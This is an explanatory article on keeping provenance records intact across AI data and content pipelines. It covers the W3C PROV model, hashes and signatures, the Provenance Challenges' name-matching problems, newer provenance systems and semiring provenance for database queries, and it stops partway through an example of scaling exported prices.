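# Keeping provenance records intact across the tools of AI data and content pipelines

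## What a provenance record is and how it can break

A provenance record describes where an item came from, what happened to it, and which people or tools acted on it. In the art trade, where the term comes from, a painting's provenance is the list of its past owners. A digital file's provenance also covers the programs that changed it, the files that went into it, when these events happened, and who was responsible. *PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) lists some uses of provenance, including deciding whether to trust a piece of information, settling who owns it, and reproducing a result. It also separates provenance from other metadata (data about data). The size of an image, for example, is metadata but not provenance.

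Lineage is the part of the record that links an output to the inputs it came from. It shows which photographs went into a model, for example, but finding out who cropped a photograph also requires the rest of the record.

People now ask such questions about the data that trains AI models, about the pictures and text that models produce, and about the actions of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by calling other programs. Little of this happens inside a single tool. A picture may go from a camera to an editing program, then to a website, a dataset and a training run, each controlled by a different party. A handoff is the point where one tool or organisation passes an item to the next, and records tend to fail there. *ProvCards* (Auge, Holitschke and Klettke, 2026) describes how, for scientific data, no single system captures the whole process, so the evidence about one result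 is scattered across databases, scripts, notebooks and outside services, each with its own format and naming.

### The PROV vocabulary

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium, which publishes the web's technical standards, issued a common vocabulary for these records called PROV. It grew out of a series of experiments called the Provenance Challenges. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) builds every record from three kinds of thing. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or even an idea. An *activity*, such as cropping a picture, happens over a period of time and acts on entities. An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's actions, and can be a person, an organisation or running software.

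Because an entity is defined by its "fixed aspects", changing one of them produces a new entity. If someone drives a car from Boston to Cambridge, Moreau and Missier treat the car in Boston as one entity and the car in Cambridge as another. Likewise, a cropped photograph is a new entity with its own line in the record, and the uncropped photograph keeps its own history.

Four relations do most of the work:

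| Relation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| used(activity, entity) | the activity took the entity as an input |
| wasGeneratedBy(entity, activity) | the activity produced the entity |
| wasDerivedFrom(new entity, old entity) | the old entity had some effect on the new one |
| wasAssociatedWith(activity, agent) | the agent had some responsibility for the activity |

wasDerivedFrom does not follow from the two relations above it. If a painter mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas, the painting session used that paint and generated the picture, but the picture was not derived from the paint. Derivation requires some actual influence, and PROV has no test for influence, so whoever writes the record decides whether there was any.

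Now take an invented case. Ana photographs a flooded street. Ben, a picture editor, crops the photograph. A captioning company writes a caption for it, a dataset team adds picture and caption to a dataset, and a laboratory trains a model on the dataset. Leaving out times and other details, the record looks like this:

```
wasGeneratedBy(photo, shooting)
wasAssociatedWith(shooting, Ana)

used(cropping, photo)
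wasGeneratedBy(crop, cropping)
wasDerivedFrom(crop, photo)
wasAssociatedWith(cropping, Ben)

used(captioning, crop)
wasGeneratedBy(caption, captioning)
wasDerivedFrom(caption, crop)
wasAssociatedWith(captioning, CaptionCo)

used(assembling, crop)
used(assembling, caption)
wasGeneratedBy(dataset, assembling)
hadMember(dataset, crop)
hadMember(dataset, caption)
wasDerivedFrom(dataset, crop)
wasDerivedFrom(dataset, caption)
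wasAssociatedWith(assembling, DatasetTeam)

used(training, dataset)
wasGeneratedBy(model, training)
wasDerivedFrom(model, dataset)
wasAssociatedWith(training, Lab)
```

The relation hadMember lists what a collection contains. In PROV, membership is not a form of influence, so the dataset also has its own wasDerivedFrom lines. To trace the model's origins, a reader starts at the bottom and works up from model to dataset to crop to photo, and then to the shooting of the photo and to Ana.

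### Where the record lives

The record can be stored inside the file, so it travels with the file and needs no network or lookup. For example, Content Credentials, an industry standard for media, attaches a signed record called a C2PA manifest to the picture or video. But every tool along the way has to copy the record forward. A program that opens an image, changes the pixels and saves a new file may drop the record because its developers didn't think to include it.

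A separate store avoids that problem, since re-saving the picture doesn't affect the record, but the reader has to find the record. *PROV-AQ* (Moreau, Hartig and colleagues, 2013) describes how this could work on the web. A server that sends a file can include the record's address in its response. A web page can also contain the link itself, as can a file in RDF, a format for linked data. *PROV-AQ* defines no such embedded link for image files, so when Ben saves Ana's photograph to his desktop, he doesn't save the link, which was only in the server's response. He can still use a query service, which takes an identifier and returns any matching records, if he knows that the service exists and which identifier it has for the photograph. He may also find several stores with contradictory records.

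The remaining option is to rebuild a record afterwards from the logs that programs keep anyway. This takes little work from the people who run the tools, and after an accident or an attack it may be the only choice. Auge and colleagues compare it with direct capture, which requires changing the workflow in advance so that each step writes its own provenance as it runs. Rebuilding avoids that change but requires a separate extractor for each kind of log, and the result is only as complete as the logs were. If Ben's editing program logged "saved crop.jpg" but not the name of the file he had opened, no extractor can recover the link to Ana's original. Auge and colleagues tested only direct capture, on a single notebook that ran two cleaning steps on weather data, so their paper doesn't show how well rebuilding works in practice.

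### Hashes and signatures

Nearly every attempt to protect a record uses two cryptographic tools, and people can easily overestimate what they do.

A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. Suppose the dataset team computes the hash of the cropped picture on Monday and gets the same value on Friday. If the hash function is sound, the team can be confident that the file hasn't changed, but the match doesn't show who took the picture or whether it was already a fake on Monday. A mismatch doesn't show how much the file changed, since re-saving the picture at slightly lower quality gives an entirely different hash even though no viewer could tell the two versions apart. Someone who can replace both the file and the stored hash can change the picture without causing a mismatch.

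A digital signature addresses that last problem. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Software computes a hash of the record and combines it with the private key to make the signature, which anyone can check with the public key. According to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the US government's specification, signatures are used to detect unauthorised changes, authenticate the signer, and let the recipient show a third party evidence that the signer signed.

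Say Ben signs a statement that contains the hash of the crop and the words "photographed by Ana". A valid signature proves that someone with Ben's private key signed that exact statement about that file. It does not prove that Ana took the photograph, or that Ben signed the statement himself, since a thief could have copied the key. Linking the key to Ben takes separate evidence, usually a certificate from a third party. The date comes from Ben's computer unless an independent service adds its own. If Ben leaves the hash out of the statement, anyone can attach his signed words to a different picture. A missing signature proves nothing, because someone may have removed it or nobody may ever have signed.

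Signatures can also become easier to forge as people find weaknesses in the mathematics behind them. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, and the findings do not affect the US standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Three days earlier the National Security Agency had told organisations that run US national security systems to make an inventory of their public-key algorithms, which include those used for signatures. Otto (2026) notes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that officials did not say that anyone had broken current encryption. For provenance the concern is mostly about old records. A reader may need to check a signature decades after Ben made it.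 If forgers have learned to fake that kind of signature by then, the check is useless unless an archive re-signed the record before they could.

### Six ways to break the photograph's record

Suppose Ben's editing program keeps no history, so nobody writes the four lines about cropping. A reader who works back from the model gets only as far as the crop and can't trace the image to Ana. This is a *capture gap*, a step that no tool recorded. Better file formats won't help, because there is nothing to put in them. Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore (2025), in *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems*, describe the problem as common in the preparation of training data, where people improvise a series of transformations and often cannot retrace them later. Their plans for yProv4ML, a library that writes PROV records during model training, include saving the full list of console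 commands and their output.

Suppose Ben's program does write the four lines into the file. He then sends the picture to the captioning company, whose server shrinks each upload and saves only the pixels. This is *loss in transit*, in which a handoff drops an existing record. The loss can also be partial, which is harder to notice. In the system that Auge and colleagues built, a record can carry notes on quality, such as a warning that a gap-filling step fell back on a simple linear method instead of the recommended seasonal one. Converting the records into a graph for analysis drops those notes, and converting the graph back into records cannot restore them. The restored record still shows that someone filled the gaps, but it no longer includes the warning about the method.

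Provenance can also break when every line of the records survives but the records can't be linked. The same picture is "crop.jpg" in Ben's record and "task-5518" in the captioning company's. PROV treats two entities as equal when their identifiers match, so a program that merges the records ends up with two pictures and no link between them. PROV's alternateOf relation can fix this *naming mismatch* by connecting two descriptions of the same thing, but someone who knows both names has to add it. The picture's hash could serve as a shared name, but only until a server shrinks the file and so changes the hash. Auge and colleagues assume that everyone's identifiers are compatible and leave matching names across organisations outside the scope of their work. That is reasonable for a first system, but the matching may well be the harder half of the problem.

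Ana now asks the laboratory whether it trained on her photograph. The laboratory's record contains used(training, dataset), which is true, but the dataset holds ten million pictures, and the training script skipped those below a certain size. This is a *granularity mismatch*, because the record describes the whole dataset and Ana asked about one item in it. If the dataset team wrote hadMember lines, a line for her photograph would show that it was in the dataset, but not that the training run read it. A missing line would not show that the photograph was absent, since a PROV collection may have members that nobody has listed.

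A *false record* can be wrong from the start. The captioning company's form requires a photographer's name, and a worker types "Ben" because the file came from Ben. Someone can also change a correct record later, for example by replacing Ana's name with an agency's. A signature made before the change makes it detectable, but a signature can't reveal the worker's mistake, because it shows only that the record hasn't changed since it was signed. Checking the record against PROV's rules helps only a little. The rules catch impossible histories, such as an activity that uses a file before the file exists, but Ben could have taken the photograph. According to the documentation of prov, a Python library for such records, conflicting assertions by two people can both be valid PROV. PROV does allow statements to be grouped in a bundle, a named set that counts as an entity and so can have its own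 author and date. With bundles, readers can see that "Ben" came from the captioning company and "Ana" from the newspaper, and decide whom to believe.

The last of the six failures is a *reading failure*, in which the record is complete and accurate but the software fails to read it. The picture reaches the laboratory with its record inside it, but the laboratory's software loads only the pixels and the caption. Other software might look for the record and fail to interpret it; according to Padovani and colleagues, the vast majority of machine-learning frameworks write provenance in proprietary formats. A reading failure is the easiest of the six to repair, because better software can read the same file again, as long as somebody has kept it. If the laboratory's software saves its own trimmed copy and deletes the original, the failure becomes a loss in transit for the next tool.

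Small losses also add up. The example has five handoffs: Ana to Ben, Ben to the captioning company, the company to the dataset team, the team to the laboratory, and the laboratory to whoever uses the model. If we assume, only for illustration, that a record has a 90% chance of surviving each handoff, independent of the others, then about 59% of records (0.9⁵) survive all five. For 90% to survive all five, each handoff would have to preserve about 98%.

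Treating the failures as independent oversimplifies, because a server that strips the record from one picture usually strips it from every picture of that kind. If each of the five handoffs still fails for a tenth of all pictures, the share that keeps its records could range from 50%, when each handoff fails on a different tenth, to 90%, when all five fail on the same pictures. A single tool that strips every record brings the share to zero, no matter how well the other four work.

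## The Provenance Challenges, an experiment in joining records

The Provenance Challenges were a series of exercises, starting in 2006, in which research groups recorded the same computation with different software and compared the results. In the second challenge, each group also had to join records made by other groups, which tested how they handled mismatched names. Most of the groups worked on scientific workflows, which are chains of programs in which each program uses the output of an earlier one.

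### The first challenge

The idea for the first challenge came from a workshop in Chicago in May 2006. Moreau, Ludäscher and colleagues (2008) recall in *The First Provenance Challenge* that people at a session on standards began to agree that they needed to know more about how and why their systems differed. They set up the challenge, which had no winner, to learn from each other's systems.

Everyone used the same workflow, which turns four brain scans into pictures of an average brain, or "atlas". It has fifteen steps in five stages:

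1. A program called align_warp compares each scan with a reference scan and works out how to reshape it to match (four steps).
2. reslice does the reshaping and produces four new images (four steps).
3. softmean averages the four images into one (one step).
4. slicer cuts a flat slice through the average along each of three axes, x, y and z (three steps).
5. convert turns each slice into an ordinary picture file (three steps).

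Until the slicing step, each image has a separate header file for its metadata. Teams could run the real programs or use dummy programs that took the supplied inputs and returned the supplied outputs, because the organisers were interested in the records, not the brain imaging.

Each team then ran nine queries on its own records. The first was to find everything that led to the "Atlas X Graphic", the finished picture along the x axis. Another was to find every run of align_warp that used a particular setting and took place on a Monday. A third was to find the differences between two runs of the workflow, after a user had replaced convert with two other programs in the second run. Two queries depended on notes that a user had attached to files, such as "center=UChicago" on some of the scans.

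Sixteen teams sent in entries, and most could handle all nine queries. But the queries were worded loosely, so teams interpreted some of them differently, and Moreau and colleagues could not say whether the answers were equivalent. The systems also differed in how they identified data. Some gave every piece of data a unique name during the run, while others assigned no names and treated finding an item as a separate query. These differences caused little trouble as long as each team searched only its own records.

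### The second challenge

The second Provenance Challenge ran from December 2006 to June 2007. Its organisers kept the same workflow but split it into three parts, and they tightened the wording of the queries. Part 1 reshaped the scans (align_warp and reslice), Part 2 averaged them (softmean), and Part 3 sliced and converted the result (slicer and convert). Each team published a separate record for each part. Under the challenge's specification, a team was then to download records of the three parts from three different teams, combine them, and run the nine queries "as if they had captured the provenance data themselves".

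Suppose a team takes Part 1 from the Karma system, Part 2 from ES3 and Part 3 from MyGrid. To answer the first query, its software starts at the Atlas X Graphic in MyGrid's record and works back to the averaged image. It then has to find that image in ES3's record, work back to the four reshaped images it was made from, and find those in Karma's record. Ten files pass from one part to the next: four reshaped images, the averaged image, and a header for each. If the software fails to recognise the averaged image, it can't trace the history any further back, and if it fails to recognise one reshaped image, it loses the history of one scan.

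Translating between the teams' formats was easier than the organisers had expected. Some systems mainly documented the steps of a process and how they connected, while others mainly documented which data depended on which. According to the organisers' summary of the second Provenance Challenge workshop, teams handled this difference without much trouble because each kind of record contained enough to work out the other. For example, a list of steps with their inputs and outputs also shows which files depend on which. Teams could usually interpret each other's records without asking for help, and when they did get in touch, it was mainly about bugs in the data.

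The Harvard team's report, PASS's *Second Provenance Challenge* (2007), shows some of what the translation involved. PASS records what programs read and write at the level of the operating system. The team wrote converters for records from two other systems, PASOA and MINDSWAP. PASOA's times were in milliseconds, but PASS expected seconds. Both sets of records stored a program's settings as a single piece of text, while PASS expected a list. MINDSWAP's record also contained the setting "-m -12" where it should have had "-m 12", apparently by mistake. A search for "-m 12" would miss the affected steps unless someone noticed the error.

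Converters could not supply information missing from the original records. Neither PASOA's nor MINDSWAP's data included the users' notes, so the two queries that relied on them returned nothing. The queries would also have returned nothing if the notes had been there but no file had matched, and a reader who sees only the result can't tell which happened. VisTrails, another workflow system, had a similar gap in its data. VisTrails' *Second provenance challenge* explains that the system did not record the intermediate files, so the closest available answer was a list of the program runs that had produced them.

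### Ten files under many names

Names caused far more trouble than formats. The PASS team wrote a tool that joined two records wherever they contained the same file name. This worked with PASOA's records because both teams had kept the file names from the challenge's sample data. The PASS team built one chain with PASOA's record in the middle and its own at both ends, and a second with the positions reversed.

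It didn't work with MINDSWAP's records, which used abstract names from the workflow description, such as "AtlasHeader". After the team stripped out the machine-readable codes, the finished pictures were all called "Graphic". The team could have listed which names meant the same thing, but felt that this would be cheating, so it never joined MINDSWAP's data to anyone else's.

Identical names caused the opposite problem. PASOA's full identifiers were the same in both runs of the workflow, so the PASS tool treated files from the two runs as the same files and merged their histories. The PASS team expected an easy fix and did not consider the error serious. A wrong join can do more harm than a missing one, though, because it produces a partly false history that looks complete instead of one that visibly stops short. The PASS team could spot the error because it knew there had been two runs.

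The VisTrails team queried its own records along with those of MyGrid and the University of Southampton. It defined one general model of workflows and wrote a small adapter for each system, which translated queries into a form that could be run on that system's records. It still had to connect the records by hand because they had no common identifiers. The team concluded that a shared model leaves two problems unsolved: efficiency and "entity resolution", which means deciding when two names refer to the same thing.

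A group at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in the United States made the largest attempt. It took records from seven teams and allowed any team's record in each of the three positions, which gives 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 possible chains. The group made a neutral list of the ten files that cross the cuts, then went through each team's record by hand and linked the team's own names for those files to the list. This takes at most 70 links, ten for each team, while matching every pair of teams directly would take 210.

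With the links in place, software assembled all 343 chains and ran the first query on each. A correct answer had to include eleven of the fifteen steps and leave out the four that produce only the y and z pictures. The group could build a fully connected workflow from the parts of all seven teams, so the records contained the information needed to join them, although someone first had to reconcile the names.

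Sorting them out took some detective work. Here is how the group identified one file, the fourth reshaped image, in three of the records:

| Record | Identifier that NCSA used | Clue that it was the fourth image |
|---|---|---|
| Karma | a long code starting "490eec0c" | a number in the name of the surrounding data field |
| ES3 | an MD5 checksum (a type of hash) | a local name ending in "resliced4.img" |
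| CESNET | one identifier for the image and its header together | the term "anatomy4" in the identifier |

CESNET's record also had a granularity mismatch. The group could find only one identifier for each image-header pair, so it linked the images and ignored the headers at the cuts. This was enough for the first query, but the joined record doesn't support queries about one of those headers alone.

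All of these clues worked because the NCSA group already knew the workflow. It knew there should be four reshaped images, so a "4" in a file name was meaningful. The group warned that software working on many unfamiliar records would rarely have such knowledge. It also suspected that it had sometimes confused a program's name with the name of one of its runs.

### Proposed fixes, and a doubt about the test

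Participants at the final workshop discussed several ways to match names. The most mechanical was to compare checksums, which works under any file name as long as the file's contents stay unchanged. But a checksum identifies a file's contents, not the run that produced it. If two runs of the workflow produce identical pictures, matching by checksum merges the runs, as PASOA's repeated names did.

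The PASS team also considered using context to identify a file by its place in the history, for example as "the file that came out of softmean". The team expected this to be slow and unreliable in a large database. It also wouldn't distinguish the averaged image from its header, since softmean produces both and slicer uses both. Other suggestions were to ask the user for help in doubtful cases and to score each match by how likely it was to be right, so that a reader could see which parts of a joined history were guesses.

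The remaining proposal was to avoid matching altogether by having the program that creates a piece of data name it and every later program use that name. This is probably the cleanest solution, but if any later tool saves the file under a new name and discards the old one, the names no longer match and the link is broken. The VisTrails team similarly suggested using common identifiers such as LSIDs (a naming scheme from the life sciences) and marking each outside file with the system it came from.

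The organisers doubted that naming was as serious a problem as the exercise made it look. Each team ran all three parts of the workflow itself, so no files passed between the teams' systems, and the teams joined only their records. In real use, the system that averages the scans has to receive them from the system that reshaped them, and that exchange might settle some of the names. The organisers had considered having several systems run the workflow together, each doing one part, but decided that this would mostly test the workflow software.

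The PASS team also found the set-up unnatural. It thought people would more often want to import a finished file with its record and then continue working on it, which involves names in a different way. It still called naming "fundamental, and a serious problem". The organisers also left open whether the teams' translation programs would work for any workflow or only for this one.

### From the Open Provenance Model to PROV

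Translation had been easy, so a common format seemed feasible. A group met in Salt Lake City in August 2007 to draft one, and released the first version of the Open Provenance Model, or OPM, that December. A revised version followed a workshop in June 2008. OPM describes history using artifacts (such as files), processes and agents, connected by five types of link.

The third challenge, in 2009, tested the new model on a different workflow. It came from Pan-STARRS, a telescope project that repeatedly scans the sky, partly to find objects that might hit the Earth. According to the description of the third Provenance Challenge, the workflow comes at the point where the University of Hawai'i's image-processing system passes files to a database that Johns Hopkins University was building. *The third provenance challenge on using the open provenance model for interoperability* (2011) reports that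 fourteen teams took part. Each recorded the workflow, exported the record in OPM, and imported and queried records from other teams.

This was a good test of the format but a less demanding test of names. Each team ran the whole workflow and exported a record covering all of it, so another team could query that record without joining it to any other.

PROV followed in April 2013. Its entities, activities and agents closely match OPM's artifacts, processes and agents. Two of the four researchers who designed the first challenge also worked on PROV. Luc Moreau co-wrote its data model, and Simon Miles co-wrote its primer.

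By then there was already evidence that a common format would not be enough. *Towards Query Interoperability*, a 2010 paper by Braun, Seltzer and colleagues, described an attempt to load PASS records into PLUS, a provenance system from the MITRE Corporation. Both systems could import and export OPM, but the researchers found that they could not use PLUS's tools to search PASS's records for workflows they didn't already understand well.

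Differences in naming were again part of the problem. PASS identifies an object by a number and a version, such as object 42, version 7, while PLUS gives each object a random identifier. The importing software therefore had to keep a table matching the two sets of identifiers, which became a burden with tens of thousands of objects.

The two systems also defined objects differently. When a file changes, PASS gives the same object a new version number, while PLUS leaves the existing object unchanged and creates a new one. The record of compiling one software package contained 21,895 PASS objects, or 152,541 if each version counted separately. PASS also recorded whether an object was a file or a running program only in the object's first version. If an export left out that version, PLUS could not determine which it had received.

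OPM didn't specify how to record a program's settings either, even though their order can matter. Some programs accept both "ignore case" and "case-sensitive" and use whichever comes last, so a record that lists the two in the wrong order describes a different computation.

OPM allowed all of these differences. Most of the trouble came in reading the records, because the importing system lacked information that was implicit in the exporting system. Braun and colleagues proposed stricter rules, including a requirement that each object state its type. They also proposed dictionaries of names. For example, PASS would export object 42, version 7 with a label for the system and machine it came from, and PLUS would store that full name next to its own identifier. They suggested explicit collections to handle granularity mismatches, so that a record about the lines of a file could be connected to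 a record about the whole file.

### Two workflow systems that both used PROV

PROV also lets systems add their own terms, so their records can still differ. Work on SHARP, a method for joining records from different workflow systems, showed this in a genomics study run partly in the Galaxy system and partly in Taverna.

The Galaxy part took DNA sequences from two samples, aligned them with a reference human genome and produced a file of genetic variants. The Taverna part looked up the predicted effect of each variant in that file and kept only the variants in certain parts of genes. If a new version of the reference genome comes out, a biologist may want to know which version the predictions were based on. Taverna's record begins with the file of variants, so the biologist would have to find the name of the genome in Galaxy's record.

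In this case a real file passed between the two systems, which the organisers in 2007 thought might resolve the naming problem. The two records still described the file as separate entities, and somebody had to connect them. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but it suggests that the problem didn't come only from the challenge's design.

SHARP hashes each file and links entities whose hashes match. This is the checksum proposal from 2007 with a newer hash function, so it too fails if anyone edits the file between the two systems.

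Next, SHARP restates both records in general PROV terms. When a system extends PROV, each of its special terms is already linked to a general one, and using those links avoids a lot of manual work writing a translation from Galaxy's terms to Taverna's. SHARP then applies PROV's own rules of inference. For example, if a record shows only that file B was derived from file A, the rules imply that some activity used A and generated B. SHARP adds that activity to the record as an unnamed placeholder. Another rule lets it merge two descriptions of the same event when at least one is a placeholder.

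The developers tried the method on 369 public PROV documents containing 217,165 statements. In 38 minutes on a desktop computer, it inferred about 1.29 million statements and found new links of influence in 318 of the documents. The method can therefore handle records of that size, but having more statements doesn't necessarily mean that a reader learns more. The most commonly inferred link between files was wasInfluencedBy, PROV's most general relation. A placeholder shows that something must have happened between two files, but not which program ran or with what settings, so it can't fill a capture gap.

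For the genomics study, SHARP condensed the joined record into a short report that a biologist can search for the reference genome. Galaxy could not export PROV at the time, so the developers first had to write a tool that produced PROV records from Galaxy's history of user actions.

### Current designs

Newer systems mostly focus on one or two kinds of break. *HyProv* (Bountris, Thamsen and Leser, 2025) deals with naming mismatches inside a single computing cluster. In its set-up, a program called Airflow decides which task to run next, and another called Kubernetes runs it on one of the cluster's machines. A task named "cpu_intensive_task_1" in Airflow might be named "cpu-intensive-task-1-dff41d38f92a4" in Kubernetes. Measurements of processor and memory use are stored under the Kubernetes name, so a scientist who knows only the Airflow name can't easily find them.

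HyProv monitors both programs during the run and stores the two names together, along with the machine that did the work. A user can then ask which tasks downstream of a given task logged a warning. HyProv finds those tasks in the workflow, looks up their Kubernetes names and searches the logs. In tests with 1,000 tasks, three such queries took 116 to 125 milliseconds on average. HyProv used an average of 0.06 processor cores and about 1.5 gigabytes of memory. The tasks were artificial, and Bountris and colleagues didn't compare HyProv with other systems. The design also needs access to both programs' logs, which is easy to arrange in one cluster. Two companies that exchange files will rarely open their logs to each other.

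Workflow Run RO-Crate mainly protects against loss in transit. An RO-Crate is a folder of research files with a description of its contents in a standard format, and the Workflow Run version adds rules for describing how a particular run produced them. Anyone who copies the whole folder also copies the record. The shared format also reduces reading failures, and several workflow systems, including Galaxy, can write it. The rules have three levels of detail. The most detailed level covers every step of a workflow, but a crate at a simpler level may describe the run only as a whole, which creates a granularity mismatch when someone asks about one step.

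In *TRACEs*, Anderson, Lofstead and colleagues (2026) attach the record to each piece of data instead of to the whole run. They point out that workflow systems usually keep provenance in a separate database, which is easily lost when someone copies or archives the data. TRACEs puts the output of every task, including intermediate results, into a container (a file that packages other files) along with its record.

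A large workflow sends its tasks to many machines, which may lack the software that normally records provenance. TRACEs therefore sends a small recording program with each task, and this program writes the record on the same machine as soon as the task finishes. TRACEs also assigns every container a unique identifier before the run begins and uses it in all later records. This follows the 2007 proposal that the creator should choose the names.

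To test this, Anderson and colleagues ran a workflow for finding genetic variants in *E. coli*. They ran it on two, four and eight machines with each of two container formats, and in all six combinations every output container held a complete record. They did not run the workflow with recording switched off, so how much overhead the recording adds is unknown.

They also used the records to investigate why the number of variants ranged from 4 to 790 across eight samples that had gone through the same workflow. Without rerunning anything, they found that all eight runs had used the same reference genome, software and commands, which left the input data as the source of the difference.

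However, the records could not show which properties of the inputs mattered. The paper points to differences in the sequencing data, such as the length of the DNA fragments and the share of duplicates. But the data come from a study of bacteria that evolved over 50,000 generations, so some samples may have had more mutations. The standard fields of a TRACEs record don't cover a sample's history before sequencing. TRACEs also can't keep the record with the data if someone copies only the data out of the container. It uses its own record format, which its developers have not yet mapped to PROV.

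ProvCards, by Auge and colleagues, splits the record into still smaller pieces. Each card describes one entity, activity or agent and refers to other cards by their identifiers. A program can write its card as soon as it finishes, even without information about the rest of the workflow. An RO-Crate usually describes a whole run, so a step outside any workflow system may not be recorded in any crate. ProvCards is meant to close that capture gap, and it should also reduce reading failures because all cards use PROV's terms.

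In their test on weather data, Auge and colleagues tried to use the record to answer 14 questions about who had done what, and how, where, when and why. They could answer eleven from the cards alone. For the other three, they had to consult the file system, the computing environment or the notebook that ran the workflow. Since one notebook had generated all the cards, the test did not include the matching that the NCSA and VisTrails teams had to do by hand in 2007.

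## Following a value through database queries and program code

The records in the Provenance Challenges mostly described whole files. People who prepare data often have narrower questions, such as where one number in a table came from, or which results would change without one customer's data. Answering these questions requires records of individual rows and cells. Database researchers have worked out how to produce such records exactly for a large class of queries, but data rarely stays in the database. In a typical pipeline, a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, selects some data and exports it to a file. A Python script then cleans the file and prepares it for model training.

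Take an example database from Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan's survey *Provenance in Databases* (2009). It belongs to an online travel portal, and has one table of travel agencies and another of the tours they sell. These are the rows that matter for boat tours:

| Row | Table | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | Agencies | BayTours, phone 415-1200 |
| t2 | Agencies | HarborCruz, phone 831-3000 |
| t5 | ExternalTours | BayTours, boat to Santa Cruz, $250 |
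| t6 | ExternalTours | BayTours, boat to Monterey, $400 |
| t7 | ExternalTours | HarborCruz, boat to Monterey, $200 |

The pipeline begins with a query for agencies that offer boat tours:

```
SELECT Agencies.name, Agencies.phone
FROM Agencies JOIN ExternalTours
  ON Agencies.name = ExternalTours.name
WHERE ExternalTours.type = 'boat'
```

The query joins the two tables, pairing each agency with its own tours. BayTours has two boat tours, so its name and phone number appear twice in the result unless the query merges identical rows.

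### Why, where and how a row got there

*Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguished two kinds of provenance for a query result. *Why-provenance* is the source data that influenced whether a result exists. For the BayTours row, it consists of two sets, {t1, t5} and {t1, t6}, either of which is enough to produce the row. A plain list of t1, t5 and t6 would not show that the portal can drop either tour, t5 or t6, and still keep the agency in the result.

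*Where-provenance* is the place a value was copied from. The phone number 415-1200 comes from the phone cell of t1, and the name "BayTours" comes from the name cell of t1. If the query had asked for ExternalTours.name instead, the output would look the same, but the name would come from t5 and t6. Where-provenance can explain why a spelling mistake corrected in one table still appears in the result.

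*How-provenance* also shows how the source rows combined. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, gave each source row a symbol and let the query do arithmetic on the symbols:

- Joining two rows multiplies their symbols, because the result needs both rows.
- Merging identical rows adds their symbols, because any one of them is enough.
- A filter multiplies by 1 if the row passes and by 0 if it fails.

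If x stands for t1, y for t5 and z for t6, the BayTours row has the annotation x·y + x·z, called a provenance polynomial. Its two terms represent the row's two derivations, one through the Santa Cruz tour and one through the Monterey tour.

Numbers can replace the symbols. SQL tables may contain duplicate rows, so suppose the portal has two copies of x, one of y and three of z. The BayTours row then appears 2·1 + 2·3 = 8 times in the result. Setting a source row's symbol to 0 shows the effect of deleting that row without running the query again. Without y, the BayTours row still appears 2·0 + 2·3 = 6 times, and without x it disappears, since 0·1 + 0·3 = 0.

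The polynomial contains more information than the sets do. If a query joins a table to itself, it can use one row twice, which gives x², so two copies of that row produce four copies of the result. Why-provenance would contain only the set {x}, which doesn't show that the query used the row twice.

Green and colleagues give an example in which two output rows both depend on source rows r and s. A plain list of contributing rows is the same for both, but their polynomials are 2r² + rs and 2s² + rs. If r turns out to be unreliable and someone sets it to 0, the first output row disappears and the second remains.

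This arithmetic works because basic relational queries only use rows jointly, as in a join, or as alternatives, as when identical rows merge. Databases also rearrange queries to run them faster, for example by filtering before a join instead of after it, and this shouldn't change the provenance record. Green and colleagues proved that the standard rearrangements leave the annotations unchanged exactly when the annotations form a *commutative semiring*. Roughly, this means addition and multiplication follow the rules of school algebra, but there is no subtraction.

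Polynomials are the most general annotations of this kind. A database can therefore calculate them once and later replace their variables with the number of copies of each row, or with true for trusted rows and false for untrusted ones.

Substituting probabilities directly into the polynomial can give the wrong result. Suppose the three source rows are correct independently of each other, x with a probability of 90% and y and z with 50% each. The BayTours row is correct if x and at least one of the tours are correct, which has a probability of 0.9 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 67.5%. The polynomial gives 90% because it double-counts the cases where all three rows are correct.

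The record still depends on how the query is written. Cheney and colleagues describe two queries that return the same rows once duplicates are merged, although one includes an unnecessary join of a table to itself. The query without the join gives a certain row the annotation t, and the query with it gives that row t² + t·t′, where t′ is another row of the table. Each record is correct for the query that ran, but a program that compares them could report a difference in the data when only the wording of the queries differs.

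### Provenance in a working database

A query for agencies with *no* boat tours doesn't fit the scheme. Deleting a tour can add a row to the result, and a polynomial built only from addition and multiplication can't represent that. Totals and averages are also harder, since deleting an input row may change the number in a result row without removing that row.

*ProvSQL* (Sen, Maniu and Senellart, 2025) handles both cases by extending the algebra. ProvSQL is an add-on for PostgreSQL, a widely used database, that rewrites each query so that annotations travel with the rows. In tests on databases of several gigabytes, tracking provenance added an overhead of around two to three times the plain query's running time. That is tolerable for an audit but a burden for a busy website. Software can instead calculate provenance only when somebody asks for it. Ordinary queries then run at full speed,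 but the source data must still be available when somebody asks.

Tracking individual cells costs more. ProvSQL's manual page *Where-Provenance* explains that this feature is off by default because it slows down every query.

Provenance has also not been fully worked out for some SQL features. Sen and colleagues write that when a query calculates totals from other totals, there is no clear definition yet of what the provenance should be for every kind of annotation. The HAVING clause, which can, for example, keep only the agencies with at least two boat tours, is also difficult. It was still a research topic in *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus* (2026).

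Sen and colleagues found that most earlier systems of this kind were unmaintained, hard to install or defunct. One of them, Orchestra, an early implementation of Green and colleagues' algebra, no longer compiles because some of the code it needs was on servers that have since disappeared.

### What happens after the export

The team now adds the tour price to its query and exports the result as a CSV file, which is a plain text table. A Python script then scales the prices to run from 0 to 1, a common step before training. It subtracts the lowest price from each price and divides by the difference between the highest and the lowest:

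| Agency | Price | Annotation in the database | Scaled price |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayTours | $250 | t1·t5 | 0.25 |
| BayTours | $400 | t1·t6 | 1 |
| HarborCruz | $200 | t2·t7 | 0 |

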